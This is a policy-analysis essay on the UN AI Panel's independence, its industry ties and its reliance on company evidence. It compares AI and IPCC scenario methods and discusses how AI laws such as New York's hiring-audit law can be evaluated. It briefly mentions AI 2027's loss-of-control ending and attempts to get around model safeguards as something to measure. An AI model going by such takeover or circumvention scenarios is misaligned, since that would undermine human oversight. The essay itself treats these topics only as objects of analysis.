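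Independence also makes it easier for ministers to ignore findings they dislike, because the AI Panel's disclaimer states that the report does not represent the views of any government or even of the UN.

Resolution 79/325 requires the Panel's members to report every year, but not to check whether the previous year's statements were right. Under its only review clause, in the final paragraph, the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue. The Panel has promised to keep revising its findings because the field moves so fast. Revising is easier than checking, because the Panel can replace an outdated statement without recording that it was wrong.

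An early article in The Global Observatory, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, raised this issue. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a researcher at UN University, argued in it that the Panel should measure risks in the same way each year so that people could tell whether AI policy was having the desired effect. Comparable figures would help, but risk could fall after a new law for other reasons, so the Panel would still need an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

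### What can governments still influence?

Governments influence who sits on the Panel. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to their nominations, and the General Assembly appoints the members. In February it voted on all 40 members as a single list, which protected individuals from being voted down. Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, because of his links to Russian institutions including a state-owned bank, but could only abstain on the whole list. The same arrangement would make it hard to remove one unsuitable member.

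Some members have helped shape policies that the Panel might one day review. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Joëlle Barral sat on France's commission on generative AI. Such people know firsthand how policy works, and a panel without them would probably make more mistakes. But even serving in a personal capacity, Matsuo would not be a detached reviewer of Japan's AI strategy. The IPCC has had a similar problem with authors who belonged to their countries' climate negotiating teams.

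All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution does not specify whether members can serve again, so those who want a second term have some reason not to annoy governments. The Assembly can consider the future of the Panel itself sooner, during the session that opens in September 2027. The Panel's first comprehensive report, the first it will have had proper time to write, is due earlier that year, so governments may decide whether to keep the Panel soon after reading it. There is no sign so far that this has made the members cautious, but there has been little time for that to happen.

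The Panel's audience also includes negotiators, who caused much of the trouble at the IPCC's Berlin session, but the stakes are lower here. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes how the link to negotiations weakened as governments redrafted the resolution. A June 2025 draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and a July draft provided for a negotiated declaration. The final text provides only for consultations on "common understandings", led by the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue. If governments later start bargaining over binding rules, they will have more reason to care how the Panel words its findings.

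Governments already have views about the report's contents. At the June briefing, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations. India wanted the Panel's members to avoid prescribing policy and to give opportunities as much attention as risks. Bengio replied that the Panel made no recommendations, since doing so would quickly politicise it. These requests were made publicly before publication, which makes them much easier to resist than a veto in an overnight session.

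South Korea asked for the Panel's advice on the value and limits of existing governance efforts. This comes close to asking for an evaluation, which does not fit Tol's view of what governments want. But it is easier for a government to ask for evaluation in general terms than to welcome an evaluation of its own law. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) proposed nine subjects for the Panel's briefs, from the environment to cybersecurity, but not whether AI laws work. The EU may have left this out because much of its own AI Act did not yet apply. The Panel nevertheless included a brief on governance instruments and their effectiveness in its plans.

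A few governments may also gain influence over the Panel by funding it. The UN provides a secretariat from existing resources, and the rest of the Panel's work depends on voluntary contributions. The Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without whom it "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". Spain also helped lead the negotiations on the resolution and hosted the Panel's first in-person meeting. At the June briefing, Bengio asked for more funding for such meetings.

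The IPCC also depends on voluntary contributions and is short of money. IPCC documents describe cuts in staff travel, a frozen post and a July 2025 letter asking governments for more. But all its member governments are potential donors, while the AI Panel has named four donors in all. The resolution requires contributions to be public, yet Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions in the report. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much the loss of one donor would harm the Panel. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling the money, so that no government's support pays for a particular piece of work. They also want a clear separation between the scientists and their secretariat, which is housed in a UN office that has its own policies to promote. The Panel has partly achieved this, since the staff who help with drafting answer to it on matters of substance.

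Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

### Members with company posts

Companies are a bigger concern for an AI panel than for the IPCC. Five of the 40 members hold posts at large companies that develop AI:

| Member | Post in the UN's published biographies |
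|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Head of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Research director at Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Chief scientist of Salesforce |
| Andrei Neznamov | Managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank |

A sixth, Román Orús, co-founded Multiverse Computing, a smaller technology firm, and is its chief scientific officer. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now runs a research laboratory. Several others have founded or run small companies. The biographies leave out shareholdings, consulting work and research grants, so six is a minimum.

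Six members from industry cannot outvote the other 34, and a panel with nobody from industry would know less about how companies build these systems. The European Union has judged the risk of industry influence differently, and excludes anyone employed by, or under contract to, an AI provider from the scientific panel that helps to enforce its AI Act.

The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep disclosing them after appointment. Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel also restricts who can attend its meetings and see its documents. But the UN has not published the members' declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC also keeps its authors' disclosures confidential, but it does have a standing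 committee to review them.

These ties could affect how members evaluate policy. Tol's point that policies have identifiable sponsors applies here too, but many of the AI measures under review are companies' own safety frameworks. The Panel reports that the instruments for governing AI are concentrated at the corporate level, so the sponsor that would lose from a critical evaluation may be a member's employer.

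### Evidence that comes from the companies

The Panel does no research and has no power to demand information, so it relies on what others publish. A good deal of that material comes from AI companies. The references in the Panel's first report include the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's technical report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, and a blog post by Google's chief executive.

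How much this matters depends on what a document is cited for. A company's safety framework is the best source for what the company has promised to do, but a poor one for whether the promise made anyone safer. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers, or groups close to them, for its claims about what AI can do. They count estimates of how quickly AI agents are managing longer tasks as evidence from groups close to developers. That seems harsh, because the Panel took those estimates largely from METR, an outside evaluator. But outside evaluators also need access to the models, and the Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of systems that exceed their own risk thresholds.

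The IPCC is in a better position than the AI assessment bodies, because researchers can check its scenarios against energy statistics and temperature records that the modellers do not control. Morocco's delegate said at the June briefing that governments had until then learned about AI from the companies creating it.

Suppose a government requires AI companies to block requests for help with cyberattacks. To judge whether the rule worked, the Panel would need to know how often people made such requests before and after the rule, and how many got through. The companies hold those records. Even a panel whose reports no government can edit would be unable to answer the question unless the companies released the records or a regulator made them do so.

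## Do AI assessments rely on idealised scenarios too?

Most scenarios that AI assessment bodies publish describe what AI systems may be able to do by a certain date, whereas the IPCC's describe what governments and industries would have to do to meet a climate target. An AI report can therefore be badly wrong about the future without making any policy look better than it is, and a more common fault in these reports is that they leave policy out.

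### The UN AI Panel's expectations

In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists its own expectations for AI in four bullet points. The first describes the present as the start of an era of AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. In the short term, the Panel expects larger models and early agents that handle real tasks. In the medium term, it expects networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, and "mature interpretability tools and established governance frameworks". Interpretability tools help researchers see how a model arrives at its output. In the long term, the Panel expects agents that improve themselves and an exponential acceleration of the technology.

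The bullets contain no dates or probabilities, and they describe a single path. The medium-term one also seems to assume that policy will succeed, because the Panel lists governance frameworks alongside robots as developments to expect. Governments and companies have to agree on these frameworks, pay for them and enforce them, so they do not follow from technical progress.

The bullet is weak evidence of a habit of assuming success, and looks more like loose drafting. An "established" framework need not be an effective one, so the wording is less optimistic than it first appears. The rest of the report is also much more pessimistic. A page or two earlier, the Panel writes that governance frameworks are not keeping pace with AI, and elsewhere it warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophe.

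The Panel reports other people's economic forecasts, which differ widely. Two of the four forecasts below concern total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

| Forecast | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 years | AI adds less than 1% to total factor productivity |
| Intermediate | 10 years | GDP is 5–7% higher |
| Survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters | To 2030 | US median of about 1.2% a year for total factor productivity, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly |
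| Full automation | Not stated | Output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from about 60% towards zero |

The survey result is ambiguous because the Panel describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity in the main text, but as total productivity growth in a footnote. At 1.2% a year, productivity rises by 12.7% in ten years. If all of that came from AI, the survey's median would be more than ten times the conservative forecast. If the figure is total growth, much of it might have happened without AI. The gap between the survey's two figures is easier to interpret. The experts think rapid AI progress would add 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points a year.

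The Panel attributes the spread among the forecasts mainly to different assumptions about how quickly people adopt AI and how many new kinds of work appear. As the Panel reports them, none of the forecasts estimates the effect of a particular policy, so they cannot overstate how well one works.

### The OECD's four futures

The OECD has produced the closest thing AI has to a standard set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four broad futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes all four in its chapter on capabilities by 2030.

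To build the four scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed nine technical experts and extended past trends. They then scored each scenario on nine human abilities, from language to handling physical objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. If progress stalls, the scores stay there until 2030. If it accelerates, AI reaches 5 on every ability except the two that involve physical work, where it reaches 4. The experts mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios and declined to give probabilities.

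They also attached numbers to the futures, using a measure developed by the evaluator METR. METR gives AI systems tasks that take human experts a known or estimated time, and works out how long a task can be before a system fails more than half the time. If that length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *H*₀ is the length at the start. For software tasks, the starting length was about two hours in late 2025 and the doubling time was seven months.

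| Future | Assumption | Length of software task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The length doubles once and then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | The doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

The table appears to use 24-hour days. October 2025 to mid-2030 is about 57 months, for which the formula gives roughly 560 hours. That is about 24 full days, or 70 eight-hour working days, so someone who read the figure as 24 working days would underestimate it by a factor of three.

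The accelerating case cannot continue for long. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times are 7 months, 6.3, 5.67 and so on. Their total never exceeds 70 months, so the formula gives tasks of infinite length before the end of 2031. The formula is a simple way to draw a steeper curve and is not a theory of how AI develops.

By early 2026, the leading AI model already appeared to have passed the limit on task length that the stalled future sets for 2030. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives a task length of 12 hours for that model, Claude Opus 4.6, which is three times the limit. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", as Understanding AI reported, partly because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight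 hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. But even half of 12 hours would be above the limit.

Policy plays a small part in all four futures. Hobbs and colleagues say that governments might speed up or slow down development, deliberately or by accident, and list this among other possible causes such as investment and technical limits. No government in these scenarios passes a specific law, and the paper doesn't estimate what effect a law would have.

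The Safety Report's projections work in much the same way. Computing power for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the chapter extends this trend to 2030. It gives the total increase as 125-fold in one place and about 3,000-fold in another, which match three years and roughly five years of fivefold growth. The chapter also cites a pilot study on the chance of a sudden acceleration, in which six years of AI progress would soon happen in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave it 8%.

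### A climate-style model of AI

One AI model does resemble the models behind Working Group III's reports. The research group Epoch AI (2025) introduced *GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, as an integrated assessment model for AI automation. It has three linked parts:

1. Investment in chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
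2. Effective compute determines what share of human work AI can do, and how many "digital workers" are available to do it.
3. People, digital workers and capital produce the world's output. Households consume some of it, and the rest becomes investment, including further investment in AI.

The second part depends on a simple rule. AI can do a starting share *f*₀ of all tasks until the computing power used for the largest model, *C*, passes a threshold *C*₀. The share *f* then rises with the logarithm of computing power until it reaches 100% at a level *T*:

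*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × log(*C*/*C*₀) / log(*T*/*C*₀)

Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks at the threshold, and full automation needs 1,000 times as much computing power. Each tenfold increase then adds 30 percentage points, so the share goes from 10% to 40%, 70% and 100%.

Users choose *T* and the other main inputs, such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding quickly and how easily AI can substitute for people. The model then calculates output, consumption, investment, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks automated, year by year.

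To decide who invests how much in what, the model has a single imaginary planner who controls the whole economy and wants to make a typical household as well off as possible. Roughly, the planner maximises

Σ *u*(*c*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

where *c*ₜ is consumption in year *t*, *u* measures how much the household values it, and *r* is the discount rate. Unlike the least-cost climate models, GATE has no target to meet. It is closer to William Nordhaus's models of costs and benefits, but it has no counterpart to climate damage, since the planner never loses anything to an accident or to someone who misuses AI.

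That omission would matter if anyone used GATE to judge safety policy. Epoch AI suggests that users could try out a cap on large training runs or a tax on hardware. In the basic version, where the planner has perfect foresight, a cap can never make the household better off, because the planner could already choose to stay below it. The model can therefore show the economic cost of a cap but not its safety benefits. Both GATE and climate models assume that everyone obeys the rules, but Tol complains that climate models make policy look too cheap, while GATE would make a safety rule look like a pure loss.

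Epoch AI acknowledges other weaknesses in its model. The model assumes that a planner coordinates all investment, but AI companies compete, so its pace of progress may be wrong. Leaving out shortages of training data could make automation look too fast, and leaving out technological progress outside AI could make growth look too slow. The model also assumes that displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce for good, and it omits rules that reserve certain jobs, such as judge, for people. The amount of computing power needed for full automation is also very uncertain.

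An optional add-on makes the model's planner uncertain about how far automation will go. The planner may then invest more cautiously in case AI reaches a plateau, but full automation always remains possible in the model's true path. Epoch AI built the model this way to study the economic effects of AI that can do everything people can. Users can delay full automation by raising *T* or limiting improvements in hardware and software, but they cannot use the model as evidence that it will happen.

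Epoch AI also wants researchers to check how well such models have matched actual events. Wilson and colleagues found that climate economists neglected this for decades. GATE is poorly suited to one such test because it produces no wages or interest rates to compare with those in the market.

### Stories about the future

Other AI scenarios are narratives. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the best known, AI 2027, in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems take over AI research while the United States and China race each other. It has two endings, one in which the developers keep racing and humanity loses control of AI, and another in which they slow down and people stay in charge. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues built the five shorter scenarios in *Advanced AI* (2025) by consulting experts and systematically combining different assumptions. In one of the five, AI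 progress plateaus.

A narrative can include things that a planner model excludes, such as espionage, rivalry and officials who misjudge a situation. AI 2027 does not describe governments that carry out the best possible policy. But a detailed story is unlikely to come true as a whole. If it depends on ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Extending METR's trend requires far fewer assumptions, but this method leaves out governments and gives no reason to expect the trend to last.

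### Four tests

Climate and AI scenarios can be compared on whether they are stylised, optimised, used in several reports and tied to a target that governments have negotiated.

| Test | IPCC mitigation scenarios | Scenarios in AI assessment reports | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimised? | Many are, for least cost | No | Yes, for the household's welfare |
| Common to several reports? | Yes, through shared storylines and databases | Partly, since the Safety Report uses the OECD's | No, though anyone can run the model |
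| Tied to a negotiated target? | Often, to the Paris temperature limits | No | No |

All scenarios simplify, so the first test reveals little about bias. The IPCC's problem comes mainly from optimisation and targets. A target leads governments to ask what meeting it would involve, and an optimising model produces a policy that works perfectly. The AI reports use neither targets nor optimisation. They could still neglect evidence about real policies, but they would not be replacing it with an idealised policy.

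Common scenarios are the condition most likely to appear next. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK's Government Office for Science says it wants its five scenarios to serve as a "shared baseline" across government. They range from slower progress than expected to a take-off (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). Some scenario builders already look to climate research. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, names the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways as one of the models for its scenarios.

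The people involved overlap too, as they do in climate research. Hobbs and colleagues thank the Safety Report's writers for their input, and Yoshua Bengio was one of the nine experts they interviewed. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, which then adopted the scenarios, and co-chairs the UN AI Panel. If the Panel also adopted them, it would be assessing futures that one of its leaders had helped to shape. Models that forecast AI progress are also beginning to be built from earlier ones, as climate models have been. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a METR researcher's forecast of when AI will automate nearly all AI research. The forecast is based on a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, from the group behind AI 2027.

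Governments are more involved in the OECD's scenarios than in the UN AI Panel's text. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge contributions from nine national delegations, including those of Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. Nothing suggests that any delegation tried to remove a scenario it disliked, and they had little reason to, since the scenarios contain no assessment of their governments' policies.

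A negotiated target might give the UN AI Panel the IPCC's bias, though adopting standard scenarios would not do so by itself. If governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, they would want to know what the limit would cost, and modellers could answer by adding it to a model like GATE. Assessors would then have many comparable results that assume everyone obeys the limit, and only a few studies, harder to compare, of how companies had responded to real limits. This argument relies on an analogy with climate research, and no AI body has yet gone through this process.

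### Why share scenarios at all?

The Panel's economic forecasts don't share common scenarios. One forecaster assumes slow adoption and another assumes full automation, so a reader can't tell whether they disagree about AI or about the economy. The expert survey avoided this problem by asking experts what they expected under the same scenarios of AI progress. The Panel reports that most of the disagreement remained even then. The experts differed mainly over how labour markets would absorb AI, rather than how far AI would advance.

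A common set of scenarios also makes it harder for a government to plan for only the future it prefers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends planning for several futures to avoid both underestimating capabilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to advances that turn out to have little practical use. GO-Science also presents its scenarios as a way to test policies against different conditions.

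Experience with climate scenarios suggests revising the OECD's set often and keeping some independent forecasts alongside it. Users tend to treat one scenario as the expected future, as many did with RCP8.5, and the lack of probabilities in the OECD's set will not stop them. Scenario builders can also share a mistake, as climate modellers did when they expected a return to coal, and a common set then spreads that mistake to everyone who uses it.

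A more basic problem for judging policy is that the present AI scenarios vary the speed of AI progress but leave the quality of government mostly unspecified. A more useful set would hold progress constant and vary what governments do, and would include at least one future in which companies evade the rules or regulators fail to enforce them.

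## What is known about whether AI policies work?

A panel can review the results of a policy only if someone has measured them, which seldom happens with AI policies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics, and reports that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. The Panel has a similar criticism of the usual measures of a country's capacity to govern AI, which count investments, training programmes and institutions. It says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how effective governance instruments are, and calls the evidence "thin".

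Researchers know how to measure the effects of AI itself. The Panel's references include a randomised trial of AI software meant to improve health workers' well-being, and three field experiments with software developers who used generative AI. An employer can give a new tool to a random half of its staff and compare them with the other half, but legislatures almost never apply a law to a random half of companies, so evaluators have to find a comparison group some other way.

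### Compliance and effect

A policy can fail because people don't obey it, or because obeying it doesn't produce the intended result. In 2023, for example, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for safety before release. Checking whether they ran the tests would measure compliance, but not whether the tests had the intended effect of preventing harm.

| Policy | What compliance means | Intended effect | Possible comparison group |
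|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's law on hiring software | Employers publish audits and notify applicants | Less discrimination in hiring | Employers in a similar city |
| Companies' commitments to the White House | Companies do what they promised | Safer AI systems | Developers that made no promises |
| Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT | The service is unavailable in Italy | Better protection of personal data | Neighbouring countries |
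| US export controls on AI chips | Restricted chips do not reach barred buyers | Slower progress in advanced AI in China | No close match |

Even a well-designed study may measure an effect other than the one the policy was meant to have. Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted about a month, while people in neighbouring countries could still use it, so an economist could compare the output of Italian programmers with that of programmers elsewhere. The comparison would show the ban's effect on their output, but not whether the ban protected anyone's personal data, which was the regulator's reason for imposing it.

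### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen applicants must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The law does not forbid biased software, but its supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with bad results, and employers to choose fairer software so as not to lose applicants.

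*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked compliance about five months after the law took effect. For the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because nobody outside a company knows whether the law applies to it. The law covers software only if the employer relies solely on the software's score, gives that score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, may have decided that the law does not apply, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result.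 Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The rate of compliance with the duty to publish could be anywhere from 4.6% to 100%, depending on how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers. It was 4.6% if all of them did, 46% if about 39 did, and 100% if only the 18 that published did.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. An audit that reveals a racial disparity could help someone bring a federal discrimination case, which can cost far more than the fine of at most 1,500 dollars a day for each violation, or 547,500 dollars a year. Enforcement depends on complaints, but applicants have little basis for complaining because they are unlikely to know whether an employer's software is covered.

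Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined the contents of the published audits. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, up to November 2024. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group's applicants that the software selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard.

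In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the ratios in their smaller sample were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each report contains many ratios. Their 13 distinct reports had 386 ratios, or about 30 each. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios would have a 71% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

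The ratios may be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, and another 40 applicants do not state their race. If all 40 were Black and the software rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45/140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If it advanced them instead, the rate would be 85/140, or 61%, and the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, in what they acknowledge is a worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

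Some audits used no data on real applicants. Auditors are allowed to use test data when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are about the same for every group on average, so such an audit would rarely find bias, however unfair the software was.

The city has done little to improve compliance. By 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller's reasons included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

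None of this shows whether New York employers discriminate less than they would have without the law. Wright and colleagues say that researchers cannot know whether it reduces discrimination, increases it or makes it harder to monitor. The law has been in force for more than three years, so its newness no longer fully explains the lack of evidence. The IPCC's early shortage of evidence largely eased with time, but time alone will not fix this one because the law lets employers decide whether to produce evidence.

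### Estimating what would have happened without the law

Measuring the law's effect requires a counterfactual. A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people subject to a policy with the change over the same period in a similar group that is not:

effect = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

Here *T* is the outcome for the group subject to the policy, *C* is the outcome for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the policy begins.

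Suppose researchers had measured the average impact ratio for Black applicants in New York and in a similar city without such a law:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.08 |
| Comparison city | 0.82 | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| Difference | | | +0.04 |

The ratio rose by 0.08 in New York and by 0.04 in the other city, perhaps because software everywhere was improving. If New York would have improved by the same 0.04 without the law, its ratio would have been 0.84, so the law added the other 0.04. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 0.08 to the law. Comparing the two cities only after the law began would give 0.02, which is too low because New York started with a lower ratio.

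To make this estimate, researchers have to assume that both cities would have followed the same trend without the law. They can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the cities' trends matched in earlier years. They also have to assume that the law didn't affect the comparison city, which is doubtful for hiring software because most employers lease it from companies that sell the same product across the country. If the New York law led one of those companies to fix its software, applicants in the other city would benefit too. In the example, the other city's entire improvement might have come from such a fix. The law would then have raised the ratio by 0.08 in New York, and the calculation would miss half of that increase.

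The published audits can't supply the figures for this calculation, because the law produced none before July 2023 and produces none for employers in a comparison city. Researchers could instead send employers in both cities fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, but they would have had to start before the law took effect.

### Why AI policies are hard to evaluate

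AI may change a great deal during a study. The Panel cites research finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, which would be an 11-fold to 64-fold increase over a two-year study. A comparison group corrects for this only if it adopts new systems at about the same speed as the group subject to the policy, and a strict law may itself slow adoption.

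There are also few comparable cases. By the Panel's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have only 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so none of them is a good guide to how China would have developed without American export controls. Most of the leading US developers made the White House commitments, which left few similar companies to compare them with.

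When only a few companies can be compared, a policy can appear to work by chance. Suppose ten companies develop advanced AI, one adopts a safety rule, and that company then has the largest fall in accidents. Even if the rule did nothing, there was a one in ten chance that this company would have the largest fall. Companies also copy one another's safety practices, so the other nine may not remain a valid comparison group.

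It is hard to tell whether a policy prevents the worst harms, because these harms are rare and prevented accidents cannot be counted. Suppose a law halves the chance of a catastrophic AI accident from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of ten years without an accident then rises from 82% to 90%. After ten such years, someone who initially thought the law was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should be only about 53% confident that it worked.

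Researchers can study more frequent events instead, such as near misses or successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They get results sooner this way, but they have to show that fewer near misses mean fewer disasters. A company could also reduce its count of near misses by looking for them less carefully.

Lawmakers can remove some of these obstacles. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send their audits to a regulator, which would publish them in one place in a standard format. They also want employers to keep old audits online and identify the version of the software. In New York, some employers replaced the first year's audit with the second at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and they often couldn't tell whether the software had changed.

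The European Union still has time to plan an evaluation of its AI Act. It has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so nobody can yet observe their effects. Researchers could use the delay to record how these systems perform before the duties apply, but they would need to start early because companies may change their products ahead of the deadline. In the eight months between the two dates, researchers could also compare systems that are subject to the duties with systems that are not, though this comparison would be limited because the two dates apply to different kinds of system.

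### How can an assessment combine studies?

An assessment body should not rely on whichever evaluation its authors happen to know. Skea and colleagues describe the steps of a systematic review, which for laws on hiring software might go as follows:

1. Set a precise question, such as whether mandatory bias audits reduce racial disparities in hiring.
2. Search the literature by a method that others can repeat.
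3. Select studies by stated criteria.
4. Extract the results and convert them to a common measure.
5. Judge the quality of each study.
6. Combine the results and assess the evidence as a whole.

A review that combines numerical results usually gives more weight to the more precise studies. If study *i* finds an effect *e*ᵢ with a standard error *s*ᵢ, a simple version of the combined estimate is

Σ(*e*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ²) / Σ(1/*s*ᵢ²)

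Suppose one study finds that audits reduced a disparity by 10%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and another finds 4%, with a standard error of 2. Weighting each result by the inverse of its squared standard error gives a combined estimate of 4.8%, which is closer to the second study's result than the plain average of 7% is. This method assumes that both studies estimate the same effect. If one law has real penalties and the other has none, the combined estimate may not describe the effect of either law.

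Reviewers also have to say how far readers should trust the result. Health researchers often use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations) to check the evidence for five possible weaknesses.

| Weakness | Question | How it could affect studies of hiring laws |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Does the way the studies were done favour one answer? | Employers with bad results withhold their audits |
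| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree? | Disparities fall in one city and rise in another |
| Indirectness | Do the studies measure what the question asks about? | Researchers count published audits and not hiring decisions |
| Imprecision | Is the range of plausible effects wide? | Only a few employers took part |
| Publication bias | Are some studies missing? | Journals reject studies that find no effect |

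The New York studies are good evidence about compliance and the quality of the audits, but they do not estimate how much the law changed hiring, so a systematic review limited to the law's effect on discrimination would have to leave them out. Where evidence is this scarce, reviewers can draw an evidence map, which shows what researchers have studied and where the gaps are without combining the results. The Panel has already made an inventory of governance instruments, so its planned brief on their effectiveness could start by recording which instruments have been evaluated and whether the evaluations measured compliance or effect.

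Systematic reviews can also be too slow. The one on carbon pricing appeared about two years after its literature search, and a review of AI policy that took as long could describe systems that nobody used any more. Skea and colleagues mention rapid reviews, and "living" reviews that are continually updated, as alternatives that balance breadth and rigour against speed. AI could do much of the searching and sorting, though they note that few of the tools for this have been rigorously evaluated.

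### The IPCC's workshop on methods

The IPCC has more evaluations than an AI panel does, but it too is still looking for a way to combine them. In February 2026 it held a workshop on methods of assessment in Reading, England, alongside another on Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge. The original proposal (IPCC, 2025) had listed ex post policy evaluation with Indigenous and local knowledge, as a kind of knowledge the IPCC might engage with. The organisers moved policy evaluation to the methods workshop, which also covered AI and systematic review.

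The briefing by Skea and colleagues gives ex post evaluation much less space than AI, covering the implications of such evaluation for the workshop in two paragraphs. It raises the problem of evaluations published outside peer-reviewed journals and suggests discussing how to combine ex post and ex ante evidence, for instance to judge how climate policy since the Paris Agreement has changed expected temperatures in 2100. The briefing calls such comparisons politically prominent but methodologically challenging.

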